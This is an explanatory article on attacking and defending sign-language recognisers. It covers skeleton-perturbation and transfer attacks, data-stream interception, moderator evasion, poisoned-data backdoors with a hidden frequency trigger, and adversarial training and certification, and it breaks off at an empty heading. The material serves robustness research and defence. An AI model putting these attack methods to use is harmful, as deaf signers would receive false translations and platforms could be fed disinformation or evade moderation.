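# Adversarial robustness of sign-language recognition in assistive communication

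## How machines read signing and how they can be attacked

Sign-language recognition uses computers to identify signs from video or sensor data. In assistive communication, it turns signing into text or speech so that deaf and hard-of-hearing people can communicate with people who do not sign. Such systems existed mainly in laboratories until August 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026) announced SL2T, a model that turns American Sign Language (ASL) into English text on a consumer phone.

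Adversarial robustness is the ability of a sign-language recognition system to keep reading signs correctly when someone alters its input or training data to make it fail. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning posted between 2021 and July 2024, but very few published attacks target signing. Most of the theory and experiments come from work on photographs, speech and general human movement. Applying them to signing takes some care, because the position of one finger can distinguish two words in a sign language.

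### What carries meaning in signing

Sign languages are natural languages with their own grammars and vocabularies. Google DeepMind says there are more than 200, while Alishzade and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Sign Language Recognition and Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, put the number above 300. No sign language is universal or a word-for-word rendering of the spoken language around it.

Linguists commonly describe a sign by five parameters: handshape, location on or near the body, movement, palm orientation, and non-manual markers (meaningful movements of the face, head or body). Two signs that differ in one parameter and in meaning form a minimal pair, like "bat" and "pat" in English. In *Phonological Perception of Sign Language Models*, Yin, Carter and colleagues (2026) give the example of the ASL signs KING and QUEEN, which have the same location and movement but different handshapes.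 HOSPITAL and PATIENT are even closer, since their handshapes differ mainly in the position of the index finger.

Whole sentences can form minimal pairs too. In ASL, "Are you ready?" and "You are ready" differ only in a raise of the eyebrows (Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues, 2026, *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*). A conditional usually combines the sign IF with raised eyebrows, though signers sometimes leave out IF and rely on facial expression alone. Signers also use space to express grammar. For example, a signer can assign the mother to one point in space and the father to another, then move the sign for "give" from the first point to the second to say that mom gives something to dad (*Machine Translation from Signed to Spoken Languages*, 2022). Signs take longer to produce than spoken words, and *Including Signed Languages in Natural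 Language Processing* (2021) presents this simultaneous use of hands, face and body as one way sign languages compensate.

Fingerspelling means spelling a written word letter by letter with handshapes. Signers use it mostly for names, technical terms and borrowed words that have no established sign. ASL signers spell with one hand and British signers with two. Fingerspelling matters for safety because the names of people, places and drugs often can't be signed any other way, and context may do little to help a reader correct a wrong letter.

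### From camera to text

Suppose a signer asks in ASL, "Are Jen and Joe married?", a sentence from the test set of Karabüklü and colleagues. The signer produces the two names, probably by fingerspelling, and the sign for "married", and raises their eyebrows to make it a question. A camera records this as a series of still frames, and a tracking program finds the hands, face and body in each one. The later steps depend on the system's design.

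SHuBERT, the openly available ASL model that Karabüklü and colleagues studied, keeps part of the image. It takes small crops of the eyes and mouth and of each hand, converts each crop into a list of numbers describing its visual features, and adds the coordinates of points on the body. An encoder trained on about 1,000 hours of ASL video from YouTube condenses these inputs. A text model called ByT5 then writes the English sentence one byte at a time, roughly a letter per step. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next byte, given the signing and the text so far.

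A text model of this kind can write fluent English from little evidence, and it can easily miss the eyebrows in the example. Karabüklü and colleagues compared the probabilities that the system assigned to the correct question and to the matching statement, here "Jen and Joe are married". On videos of yes/no questions, the system assigned the statement a higher probability more than nine times in ten.

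Other systems discard the picture and keep only pose landmarks, the coordinates of tracked points on the hands, face and body, also called a skeleton. In SL2T, the phone extracts the landmarks and sends only those to a server, which produces the text, so the video can be deleted at once. *SignGPT* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that represents each frame with 230 values: three coordinates for each of 72 joints, ten values for facial expression, and four for the turning, travel and height of the whole body. At 30 frames a second, a three-second question becomes 20,700 numbers. Anything the tracker misses is permanently lost, as is any facial detail that ten values cannot express.

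The choice between pixels and landmarks affects which signs a system confuses. Yin and colleagues tested this on 259 minimal pairs in ASL. They compared the representations that a model computes just before its final answer, checking whether two people making the same sign produced more similar representations than two people making the two signs of a pair. For pairs that differ in handshape, the landmark model separated the signs better than an untrained version of itself in 86% of cases, compared with 69% for the pixel model. For pairs that differ in location, the pixel model did better, at 81% compared with 68% for the landmark model. Neither model separated HOSPITAL from PATIENT.

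A product trained on both words might do better than that last result suggests, because the researchers deliberately removed all the tested signs from the training data. A third model in the same experiment, trained on general human action instead of signing, beat its untrained version on fewer than 2% of the pairs. Evidence about action recognition is therefore a weak guide to how a sign recogniser will behave.

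### Three tasks and five measures

Isolated recognition classifies a clip that contains one sign. Continuous recognition identifies the sequence of signs in an unsegmented sentence, which is harder because each sign blends into the next. The output is usually a string of glosses, written labels such as KING that stand for signs. Sign-language translation produces a sentence in a written or spoken language. Older translation systems converted signing to glosses first and then to text. Many newer ones, including SL2T, translate signing directly into text, since glosses leave out much of what the face and the signing space express. All of these methods use camera input, but *Visual Hand Gesture Recognition with Deep Learning* (Foteinos, Linardakis and colleagues, 2025) also describes a separate branch of gesture recognition that relies on gloves, muscle sensors or sound.

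An isolated recogniser chooses from a fixed list of perhaps a few thousand signs, so an attack can only make it choose the wrong one. A translator can produce any sentence, so an attack may result in gibberish, which a reader will notice, or a fluent sentence with one false detail, which a reader may not.

Five measures recur in this field:

- Accuracy is the share of inputs that a system labels correctly.
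- Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and surplus words or glosses in the output, divided by the number in the correct sequence.
- BLEU scores a translation by how many words and short word sequences it shares with a reference translation.
- BLEURT uses a trained language model to estimate how close a translation is in meaning to the reference.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended error.

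For continuous recognition, *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (Ni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists a best word error rate of 17.9% on German weather broadcasts and 24.1% on everyday Chinese signing. Roughly one gloss in five is therefore wrong even without an attack, and an attack success rate means little without that baseline. The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal, because causing any wrong answer is far easier than causing a particular one.

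The two translation scores measure harm poorly. In *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase the output of four systems that translate German Sign Language. The best system's BLEU score fell from 28.2 to 12.7, while its BLEURT score hardly changed. BLEU can also be too high. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) reports that scores remain substantial when the signing is badly corrupted, because a model can earn points from the regularities of the written language alone. BLEURT is less affected by paraphrase, but it rates the sentence as a whole. In tests by Karabüklü and colleagues, questions marked only by the eyebrows and questions with words like "who" or "when" received nearly the same BLEURT scores, 0.52 and 0.54, but the system ranked the right sentence first in only 9% of the eyebrow pairs, compared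 with 75% of the others. A drop in BLEU alone therefore does not show how often an attack made the translation misstate what the signer meant.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it, while its meaning to a competent human stays the same. Researchers showed in 2004 that such inputs could defeat spam filters, and from 2013 that they also defeat deep neural networks. The usual mathematical form appears in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let x be the input, written as a list of numbers, and y the correct answer. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change d that solves

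maximise L(x + d, y), where no entry of d is larger than e in either direction.

The limit e is meant to keep d too small to matter to a human. Other measures of the size of d exist, but this one is common and easy to work with.

Trying every possible d is hopeless, so attackers use the gradient, which gives for each input number the direction in which the loss rises. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every number by the full amount e, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

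x′ = x + e · sign(gradient of L).

A toy recogniser with two inputs shows how the attack works. Let x₁ be how far the index finger extends and x₂ how far the thumb extends. The recogniser computes a score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and outputs "sign A" if s is positive and "sign B" if it is negative. Suppose someone makes sign A with x = (0.50, 0.60). Then s = 1.50 − 1.20 = 0.30, and the output is correct. The loss rises as s falls, so the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. Changing each input by e = 0.10 gives (0.40, 0.70), so s = 1.20 − 1.40 = −0.20 and the output changes to "sign B".

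The score moved by e times the sum of the weights, 0.10 × (3 + 2) = 0.50. With only two inputs, the attacker needs a fairly visible change. With the 20,700 numbers of the three-second question and a weight of 0.1 on each, a change of 0.001 per number would shift the score by about 2. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* rests on the observation that neural networks behave linearly enough for many tiny changes to add up. One image classifier in that work misclassified 89.4% of the inputs made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

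Real models are also nonlinear, so a single large step can fail. Add the term −60(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.6) to the toy score. The starting score is still 0.30 and the gradient there is the same, but the one-step attack now raises the score to 0.40, making the recogniser more certain of the right answer. The iterated method, projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves any number that is more than e from its starting value back to that limit. With steps of 0.04, it runs as follows.

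| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.06 | A |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | −0.16 | B |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.32 | B |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.40 | B |

The best direction for x₂ reverses after the first step, and the one-step attack cannot adjust for this. Mądry and colleagues ran the iterated method from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find inputs with much higher loss, and proposed the method as a standard test. They also trained a model on the worst inputs the attack found, as a defence. Their best network for small colour photographs classified only 46% of them correctly under attack.

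All those figures come from images, where a small e almost guarantees that people won't notice the change. But *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026), a study of general action data, points out that numerically small noise in skeletons can look wrong at once, because people are very sensitive to implausible body movement.

If a change within e moves the index finger far enough to turn HOSPITAL into PATIENT, a model that outputs PATIENT has classified the altered skeleton correctly. The attacker has forged a different sign, not fooled the model, and only a fluent signer can tell the difference. A study that sets e by numerical size alone, without asking signers what the altered skeleton means, may therefore count some forgeries as model failures.

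### Who would attack, and why

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model and can compute its gradient, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and read the answers. Black-box attackers can still estimate the gradient from repeated queries, usually fewer than 1,000 with recent methods, according to NIST. They can also build an attack on a substitute model, which may then work on the target.

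What the attacker can change matters more for signing, and the most direct option is to alter the data stream between the camera and the model. Malicious software on a phone could shift the landmarks before the phone sends them to the server. The person across the table would see ordinary signing but read a false sentence. But anyone with that much control over the phone could probably replace the text on the screen, which is far less work. Subtle changes to the input make sense when the attacker controls the input but not the output. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes such a case for speech, in which someone replaces part of the audio in an online video and the platform's own translator then produces the attacker's message. The signed equivalent would be a doctored video of a Deaf public figure, captioned automatically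 on a large platform and made for disinformation or defamation.

An attacker can also poison the training data, usually to plant a backdoor that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a trigger is present. NIST notes that the attacker must both corrupt training examples and later get the trigger into a live input. Large sign collections draw on public video and volunteers, so an attacker could contribute corrupted examples. YouTube-ASL, for instance, holds about 1,000 hours of video from more than 2,500 signers. A dishonest supplier of data or ready-made models could also plant a backdoor, though it is harder to say what such a supplier would gain from targeting a sign recogniser, beyond sabotage or extortion.

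A bystander has no access to the software but can change the scene. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with stickers and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. The speech-translation work includes a similar scenario, in which somebody plays a crafted sound during a conference. For signing, a bystander might use a patterned poster, a screen or a moving light behind the signer, plausibly as a prank, to harass someone or to disrupt a public event. If the system keeps only landmarks, the attacker has to make the tracker misplace or lose points, which gives less precise control than editing the landmark data directly.

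Finally, a person can change how they sign to fool the machine. They have a motive when the machine controls access or screens content. For example, somebody might sign a threat so that human viewers understand it but an automatic moderator does not. Identity checks show how common this sort of evasion can become. NIST cites more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face-recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and images of other people, to claim unemployment benefits. Signers have little reason to evade recognition in conversation, where they want to be understood and are normally the victims of a misreading.

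NIST's real-world cases come from face recognition, phishing detection and malware, and none involves signing. They suggest that attackers prefer simple methods. Analysts reviewed 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients. An attack on a sign recogniser outside the laboratory would probably use similarly simple methods.

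Crude attacks are easy to confuse with distribution shift, a difference between training and use that nobody planned as an attack, such as a new signer, poor light or an odd camera angle. Yin and colleagues measured the effect of one such shift when they moved their models to a second ASL collection with different prompts and filming conditions. The share of minimal pairs on which the landmark model beat its untrained version fell from 81% to 49%, and the pixel model's share fell from 70% to 45%.

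Attacks and shift need separate tests. An attack test searches for the worst case among small changes to one input, while a shift test measures average performance on inputs from new people and places. A recogniser that withstands every change smaller than e may still fail on a signer whose hands move quite differently from those in the training videos. It may also do well on a hundred new signers but fail when an input is changed in a way that none of them would ever produce by chance.

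## Altering the tracked skeleton: the 2023 attack on sign recognition

Many sign-language recognisers work from pose landmarks alone. *A Closer Look at Skeleton-based Continuous Sign Language Recognition* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for this design: it copes better with visual noise, protects privacy and needs less computing power. It also lets anyone who can edit a fairly short list of coordinates control everything the recogniser receives.

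*Adversarial attacks on skeleton-based sign language recognition* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the few published attacks on such systems. The researchers altered extracted skeletons so that sign recognisers misclassified them, and varied the settings to find the most effective attack. They also tested the altered skeletons on other models and proposed adversarial training as a defence. Their abstract reports that the recognisers were vulnerable and that the attack transferred between models, but it gives no success rates, so the recognisers may have failed on most clips or only a few.

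Detailed figures exist for attacks on the recognition of general human actions, such as drinking or kicking, and Li, Han and colleagues cite several of these attacks. Sign recognition and action recognition use many of the same methods. ST-GCN, an action-recognition network, treats each joint as a node in a graph, linked to neighbouring joints along the bones and to itself in nearby frames. Each layer mixes a joint's numbers with those of its neighbours. After nine layers, the whole clip is reduced to 256 numbers, which are used to classify it. A small error at one elbow can therefore affect the numbers for other joints and other frames.

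Researchers later adapted ST-GCN to signing, as *Skeleton-Based Sign Language Recognition Using a Dual-Stream Spatio-Temporal Dynamic Graph Convolutional Network* (2025) describes. In *VSNet*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise mainstream skeleton models for still treating signing as ordinary movement and neglecting its linguistic features. The attack methods therefore probably carry over to sign recognisers, though it is much less certain that their success rates do.

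### Attacks on action skeletons, 2019 to 2021

Plain adversarial noise works badly on skeletons, because it stretches bones and makes the body tremble. Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, dealt with this by repairing the skeleton during the attack. Their method, CIASA, repeats the following steps:

1. Compute how each coordinate should move to make the model favour the attacker's chosen label. Add a penalty for jerky motion and another for poses that a second network recognises as unnatural.
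2. Move the joints a little in that direction.
3. Pull back any joint that has strayed beyond a fixed limit.
4. Starting from the base of the skeleton, restore every bone to its original length.

The jerkiness penalty uses acceleration, which for a joint at position p(t) in frame t is p(t+1) + p(t−1) − 2p(t). A joint that shifts by the same amount in every frame adds nothing to the acceleration. With full access to the model, Liu and colleagues made it classify more than 99% of clips as the action it had ranked least likely.

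Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, wrote the physical limits as explicit constraints. Bone lengths could change by about 1 to 3%, joint angles by 6 to 12 degrees and speeds by up to 10%. The attack raised the penalty for each violation until the skeleton roughly met these limits. It reached 100% success when any wrong label would do. Producing a particular label was harder, and targeted success against one network fell from 99.7% to 22.3% when the researchers weighted violations ten times more heavily.

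Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, built a measure of visible change into the attack itself. Their method, SMART, minimises

0.4 × (classification loss) + 0.6 × (perceptual loss).

The classification loss falls as the model's output moves towards the wrong answer. The perceptual loss grows with changes in bone length, joint position and acceleration. On average across five models, SMART caused a wrong answer on 97 to 99% of clips, depending on the dataset, and a specific wrong answer, chosen at random, on 72 to 90%. It most affected the joints with high speed and acceleration. In signing, these would usually be the hands, which also carry much of the meaning.

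Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, went the other way and changed nothing except bone lengths. Each bone gets one scale factor b for the whole clip, and the attack rebuilds the skeleton outwards from the base of the spine:

new joint = new parent joint + b × (old joint − old parent joint).

If a forearm is 25 cm long and b is 1.1, the wrist moves 2.5 cm further from the elbow, and the hand moves with it. The attacker has only about 30 numbers to choose, compared with thousands in the other attacks. Even so, changing bone lengths by up to 10% fooled an ST-GCN model on more than 70% of clips from HDM05, a motion-capture collection. On the larger NTU collection, recorded with a depth camera, the attack succeeded on only a little over 10% of clips under the same limit.

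The researchers also attacked one body part at a time on HDM05. Success rates for different limits on the change in length were as follows.

| Bones changed | Up to 10% | Up to 20% | Up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 34.1% | 67.2% | 75.8% |
| Trunk | 12.6% | 28.9% | 40.7% |
| Shoulders | 9.3% | 25.1% | 41.4% |
| Wrists | 2.4% | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Head | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Feet | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
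| Hands | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The last row may understate the risk to signers. A model can recognise the actions in HDM05, such as hopping, punching and sitting down, without using the fingers, and changing bones that a model doesn't use has little effect. A sign recogniser has to rely on the fingers, so the same attack might be far more effective against one. The high figure for the legs matters less, because sign recognisers commonly leave the legs out. SAM-SLR, for instance, keeps only points on the hands and upper body. *Skeleton Aware Multi Modal Sign Language Recognition* (2021), which introduced SAM-SLR, reports that it won a 2021 challenge on isolated sign recognition.

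### When the attack changes the sign itself

None of the limits above guarantees that a fluent signer would still read the original sign. The ASL signs UGLY and DRY, for example, are a textbook minimal pair. In both, a bent index finger moves sideways across the face, at the nose for UGLY and perhaps 6 cm lower, at the chin, for DRY.

In a simple one-step version of their attack, Liu and colleagues fooled the recogniser on more than 90% of action clips when each joint could move by up to one twentieth of the skeleton's height. For a person 1.70 m tall, that is 8.5 cm. With that allowance, an attacker could take a recording of UGLY and lower the hand by 6 cm throughout, letting the elbow follow so that no bone changes length. The shift is constant, so it adds no acceleration, and the pose looks human because people sign DRY that way. The altered skeleton passes every check, but it now shows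 DRY, so a recogniser that outputs DRY is correct.

The limit could be smaller. If two signs lie a distance D apart, the sets of skeletons within e of each overlap once e exceeds D/2. To avoid overlap between UGLY and DRY, e would have to stay below 3 cm, and lower in practice because people don't all sign in exactly the same place. An attack could still work within such a limit. At the equivalent of about 1.7 cm, Liu and colleagues' iterated attack changed 78 to 89% of NTU action clips to the chosen label, though action data can't show whether sign recognisers are equally fragile at that scale.

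Fingers are a harder problem than location, because moving one fingertip a few centimetres can turn one handshape into another. *Isolated Sign Language Recognition With Multi Scale Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) calls hand and finger details crucial for telling many similar signs apart. The NTU skeleton has 25 joints for the whole body and marks only the thumb and the tip of the hand, so it can't represent the difference between HOSPITAL and PATIENT. Liu and colleagues also left fingers and toes out of their test for natural poses because they considered them noise. An attack on sign data would need its own limits for finger joints, and for facial points if the recogniser uses them.

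The best human evidence on skeleton attacks comes from Wang and colleagues, who recruited 41 people for three studies. In one, viewers watched an attacked skeleton for six seconds and chose between the original label and the wrong label the model had given. They chose the original in 93% of trials. In another, they saw the original motion beside a second one and judged whether the second had been changed. They missed the attack about 82% of the time, even with fast movements slowed down. The researchers excluded participants who did poorly on pairs where both motions were the same. In the third study, people found SMART's motions more natural than those from simpler attacks.

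That first test would be too easy for signing because viewers choose between only two labels and can pick the right one by elimination, whereas a person in conversation gets no such list. It would also be too hard for people who don't know the language, who can tell drinking from jumping but not UGLY from DRY. A better test would show fluent signers a mix of altered and unaltered skeletons and ask them to name each sign without a list. The unaltered clips are needed because a stick figure may be ambiguous even before it is altered. Similarly, Wang and colleagues had to leave NTU out of their human studies because its original skeletons jitter.

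An attack would then count as successful only when the model is wrong and signers still read the original sign. Suppose the model misclassifies 90 of 100 attacked clips, but signers read the original sign in only 60 of those 90. The attack success rate would be 60%, because signers read the other 30 clips as a different sign or can't read them at all.

The harm an attack does also depends on how accurate the recogniser was beforehand. Tanaka and colleagues and Wang and colleagues attacked only clips that the model had first classified correctly, which is sensible but leaves its ordinary errors out of the results. The sign recogniser in *LGF-SLR* (2025) is right on 96% of clips in AUTSL, a Turkish collection, but on only 53% in WLASL2000, an ASL collection with a much larger vocabulary. An attack that succeeded on half of the correctly classified clips would cut its accuracy to 48% on AUTSL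 and about 26% on WLASL2000.

### Attacking a model without access to it

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks with white-box access, which the maker of a commercial recogniser would normally withhold. An attacker who relies on a substitute model needs a skeleton altered to fool that model to fool the target as well. Li, Han and colleagues report such transfer between sign recognisers. The action studies, all using NTU, show how much transfer can vary.

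| Study | Substitute model | Target model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ST-GCN | three versions of 2s-AGCN | 86–93% |
| Zheng and colleagues | HCN | another HCN | 25–33% |
| Zheng and colleagues | HCN | 2s-AGCN | 16–22% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2s-AGCN | DGNN, AS-GCN or SGN | about 98% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2s-AGCN | MSG3D | 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | DGNN | AS-GCN | 7% |

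These studies used different limits and attack methods, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the last three rows come from the same attack on the same dataset, and their results range from almost total success to almost total failure. A sign study that reports transfer between two or three models could get a result anywhere in that range, depending on the models used.

In *TASAR*, Diao, Wu and colleagues (2024) investigated why attacks built on one skeleton model often fail on another. They measured how sharply the loss changes when a model's weights change slightly, and found much steeper loss surfaces in skeleton models than in an image classifier. An attack tuned to a narrow, steep region of one model is likely to fail on another because the second model's steep regions lie elsewhere. Consistent with this, attacks built on CTR-GCN, which has a flatter surface than ST-GCN, transferred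 better.

Their remedy was to attack many slightly different models at once. They left the substitute model unchanged, attached several tiny networks to its output, and trained these to work even with random noise in their weights. They then searched for a change to the skeleton that fooled the whole group. The attack also accounted for how joints move from frame to frame, and it transferred better than the other methods they compared. Earlier attacks transferred poorly overall, and their success depended heavily on the choice of substitute, so claims of easy transfer between skeleton models look too general.

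Attackers can also query the target directly. Cao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Bones of Contention*, assume the attacker sees only the model's top answer and can submit a limited number of clips. Their attack uses a substitute model to find the joints that matter most for the label, then alters only those joints in the target's input, keeping bone lengths steady and the motion smooth. In a trial on 100 clips, the choice of joints hardly varied from frame to frame. Across ten action models, the method needed far fewer queries than BASAR, an earlier attack of the same kind. Someone with their own copy of a sign-recognition app could take their time trying this, unless the provider limited or monitored queries.

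The same researchers found an even simpler weakness that an attacker can exploit without any queries. They replaced body parts that should be irrelevant to the action. A person can drink water while sitting, crouching or kneeling, yet replacing the lower body often changed the models' output. *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also requires no model access, training data or queries, but it computes small changes instead of replacing body parts. Cao and colleagues describe that attack's success rate as low.

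Swapping the legs would not affect a recogniser that discards them. A closer equivalent in signing would be to move the idle hand during a one-handed sign or change how the signer sits. Fluent signers would again have to check the result, because a resting hand can hold part of an earlier sign, and a turn of the body can show who is speaking in a reported conversation.

### Could a person perform the attack?

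All the attacks with high success rates edited stored coordinates. To reproduce one physically, a signer would have to shift many joints by prescribed amounts in each frame, about every 33 milliseconds with an ordinary camera. Two natural repetitions of the same sign probably differ by more than those amounts. Tanaka and colleagues call such coordination almost infeasible. They suggest that somebody could wear concealing clothes or a false arm extension to make the tracker misjudge bone lengths, but they tested only altered data.

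Liu and colleagues came closer to a physical test by using computer graphics to turn 240 attacked action skeletons into realistic videos, running a tracker on them and classifying the skeletons it recovered. Accuracy was 53.3% for unattacked clips and 38.9% for attacked ones, so the attack still had some effect, though it no longer reliably produced the label the attacker wanted. Rendering and tracking lowered accuracy more than the attack did, since the same model scores about 88% on the original NTU skeletons. The test also did not require anyone to perform the movements. *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks Against Skeleton Action Recognition* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on planted triggers, describes the earlier adversarial attacks as confined to digital settings and ineffective in physical ones.

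Larger, less precise changes are more realistic. Cao and colleagues imagine a person under surveillance who keeps shifting irrelevant parts of the body to confuse the system. A signer could similarly try to get past an automatic moderator, for example by exaggerating body movements or signing from an odd posture. This would take only trial and error, without gradients, and human viewers would still understand the message.

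An attacker would carry out the precise attacks in the data stream. Cao and colleagues describe an attacker who intercepts a skeleton on its way to recognition in the cloud and replaces it. This could happen, for example, on SL2T's link between phone and server, if the attacker could alter the landmarks but not the returned text.

### Adversarial training and its tests

Adversarial training, the defence that Li, Han and colleagues propose, teaches a model with attacked examples. In symbols, it chooses the model's weights w to

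minimise the average over training clips of [ the maximum of L(w, x + d, y) over all allowed d ].

For each batch of clips, the trainer attacks the current model, labels the altered skeletons with the original signs and adjusts the weights so that the model classifies them correctly. This changes the model, so the next batch needs a new attack. Training takes several times as much computation as usual because every step of every attack requires another pass through the network.

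In image recognition, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tanaka and colleagues found an exception when they trained two action-recognition models, ST-GCN and SGN, against bone-length changes of up to 10%. Both became harder to fool with that attack. ST-GCN's accuracy on unaltered HDM05 clips also rose from 86.1% to 89.8%, although SGN's fell from 96.1% to 95.5%.

The gain probably has little to do with security. Training ST-GCN on randomly rotated skeletons, with no attack involved, also raised its accuracy to 89.8% and cut the success rate of the 10% attack by about 20 percentage points. SGN had already been trained with rotations and gained nothing more. The simplest explanation is that varied bone lengths work as extra training data, much like adding people with different proportions. Sign recognition might benefit too, since Nakamura and Jing (2025), in *Skeleton-Based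 Data Augmentation for Sign Language Recognition Using Adversarial Learning*, note that sign data are hard to collect and that small, unbalanced collections lead to overfitting. But bone lengths are unusually safe to vary, because a sign means the same thing however long the signer's arms are.

Adversarial training with freely moved joints is riskier. If the limit on movement is large enough to turn UGLY into DRY, the training will include skeletons that show DRY but are labeled UGLY. Other clips will teach the opposite. The model can reduce this conflict only by relying less on the hand's location, which makes it worse at a distinction signers need. Its score under attack might still improve if the evaluation counts the same altered skeletons as attacks. A developer should therefore test the trained model on minimal pairs as well as on attacked clips.

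A defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works. Tanaka and colleagues tested their trained models against the attack used in training, so an attacker who moved joints instead of stretching bones might still succeed. Zheng and colleagues defend assuming that the attacker has full access by arguing that secrecy offers little protection. Nobody can be sure what an attacker knows, and an attacker can inspect a recogniser that runs on a user's own device.

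Zheng and colleagues' own defence makes 50 copies of the incoming skeleton, adds random noise to each, smooths each over five or seven frames, and combines the model's answers. Under attacks that sought any wrong answer, accuracy was 40 to 62%, compared with 87 to 95% for the same models on clean data. This is a large improvement over the undefended models, which the attack had fooled every time. But they describe no attack designed to defeat the noise and smoothing.

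Suppose the defence replaces each position with the average of three neighbouring frames. If an attacker who doesn't know this moves a fingertip by +1, −1 and +1 cm in successive frames, averaging reduces the shift to a third of a centimetre. An attacker who knows about the averaging would move it by +1 cm in every frame, which preserves the full shift. The attacker can also largely overcome the random noise by adding similar noise to many copies of the input, computing the gradient for each and following the average. An evaluator should do the same, and should check that the attack gets stronger with more steps and larger limits on movement. If it doesn't, the attack is probably broken and the apparent robustness can't be trusted.

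Smoothing that removes an attacker's jitter could also remove part of a fingerspelled name. At 30 frames a second, five frames last a sixth of a second, about as long as a quick signer may spend on one letter. *Isolated Sign Language Recognition With Multi Scale Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks* describes cameras at 25 to 30 frames a second as already too slow for fingerspelling and many fast signs, because motion blurs the fingers.

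Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. If the model gives the right label for at least a share p of noisy copies, and no other label for more than a share q, then its majority answer can't change for any alteration smaller than

R = (s/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)],

where s is the spread of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, R is about 1.28 times s. Zheng and colleagues certified roughly half of the action clips at a radius of 0.5, at a cost of 10 to 20 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Their attacks on the same network had an average size of 0.24 to 0.40 when any wrong label would do, so the radius is large enough to be useful. It holds against every attacker, including one who knows the defence. For a sign recogniser, though, the same guarantee would become a defect wherever the radius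 reached another sign, because the model would then be certain to keep answering UGLY to a signer who had moved to DRY.

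## Poisoned training data: a backdoor in Greek Sign Language recognition

The attacks on skeletons alter the input to a trained recogniser. An attacker who can reach the training data can instead change the recogniser itself. In *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used poisoned training data to plant a backdoor in four recognisers of Greek Sign Language. When a clip contained the trigger, the models almost always output the attacker's chosen sign, whatever the person had signed. They still worked well on ordinary clips.

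The attacker in this scenario knows which signs the recogniser will cover and can add mislabelled clips to its training set, but doesn't know which model the developer will train. The attacker must later add the trigger to each target clip, which is easier with a reposted recording than in a live conversation. The same trigger works on any clip, so the attacker needs no new computation for each one.

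### A trigger spread across frames

The simplest video backdoors repeat an image trigger, such as a small white square, in every frame. *Look, Listen, and Attack* (2023) extended image attacks to video this way and also varied the trigger from frame to frame. A white square is easy to see, and a program can find it by examining single frames. Li and colleagues wanted a trigger that would not show in any single frame.

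Their method treats a video as a sum of wave patterns that vary across the picture and over time. A Fourier transform calculates how strongly each pattern is present. The attacker slightly raises the strength of some patterns, converts the result back into a video and labels it as the target sign. If x is the original clip, B the sum of the selected patterns and δ the added strength, the altered clip is

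x′ = x + δB,

apart from small corrections that keep every pixel within the valid range.

Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 100, 104, 103 and 101 in four successive frames, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker adds the pattern +2, −2, +2, −2. The new values are 102, 102, 105 and 99. None of them looks unusual, and a check of single frames would find only a change of 2. But adding the first and third values and subtracting the other two gives −2 for the original clip and 6 for the altered one. A model that combines frames can learn to respond to this kind of difference, which grows with the number of frames and pixels.

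The hands stay where they were, so people should still read the original sign, and the attack avoids accidentally forging a different one. Li and colleagues judged the trigger's visibility with two measures of image quality, on which it did better than four of five older triggers. They acknowledge that these measures don't always match what people see, so a viewing test would have been stronger evidence.

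### The Greek Sign Language experiment

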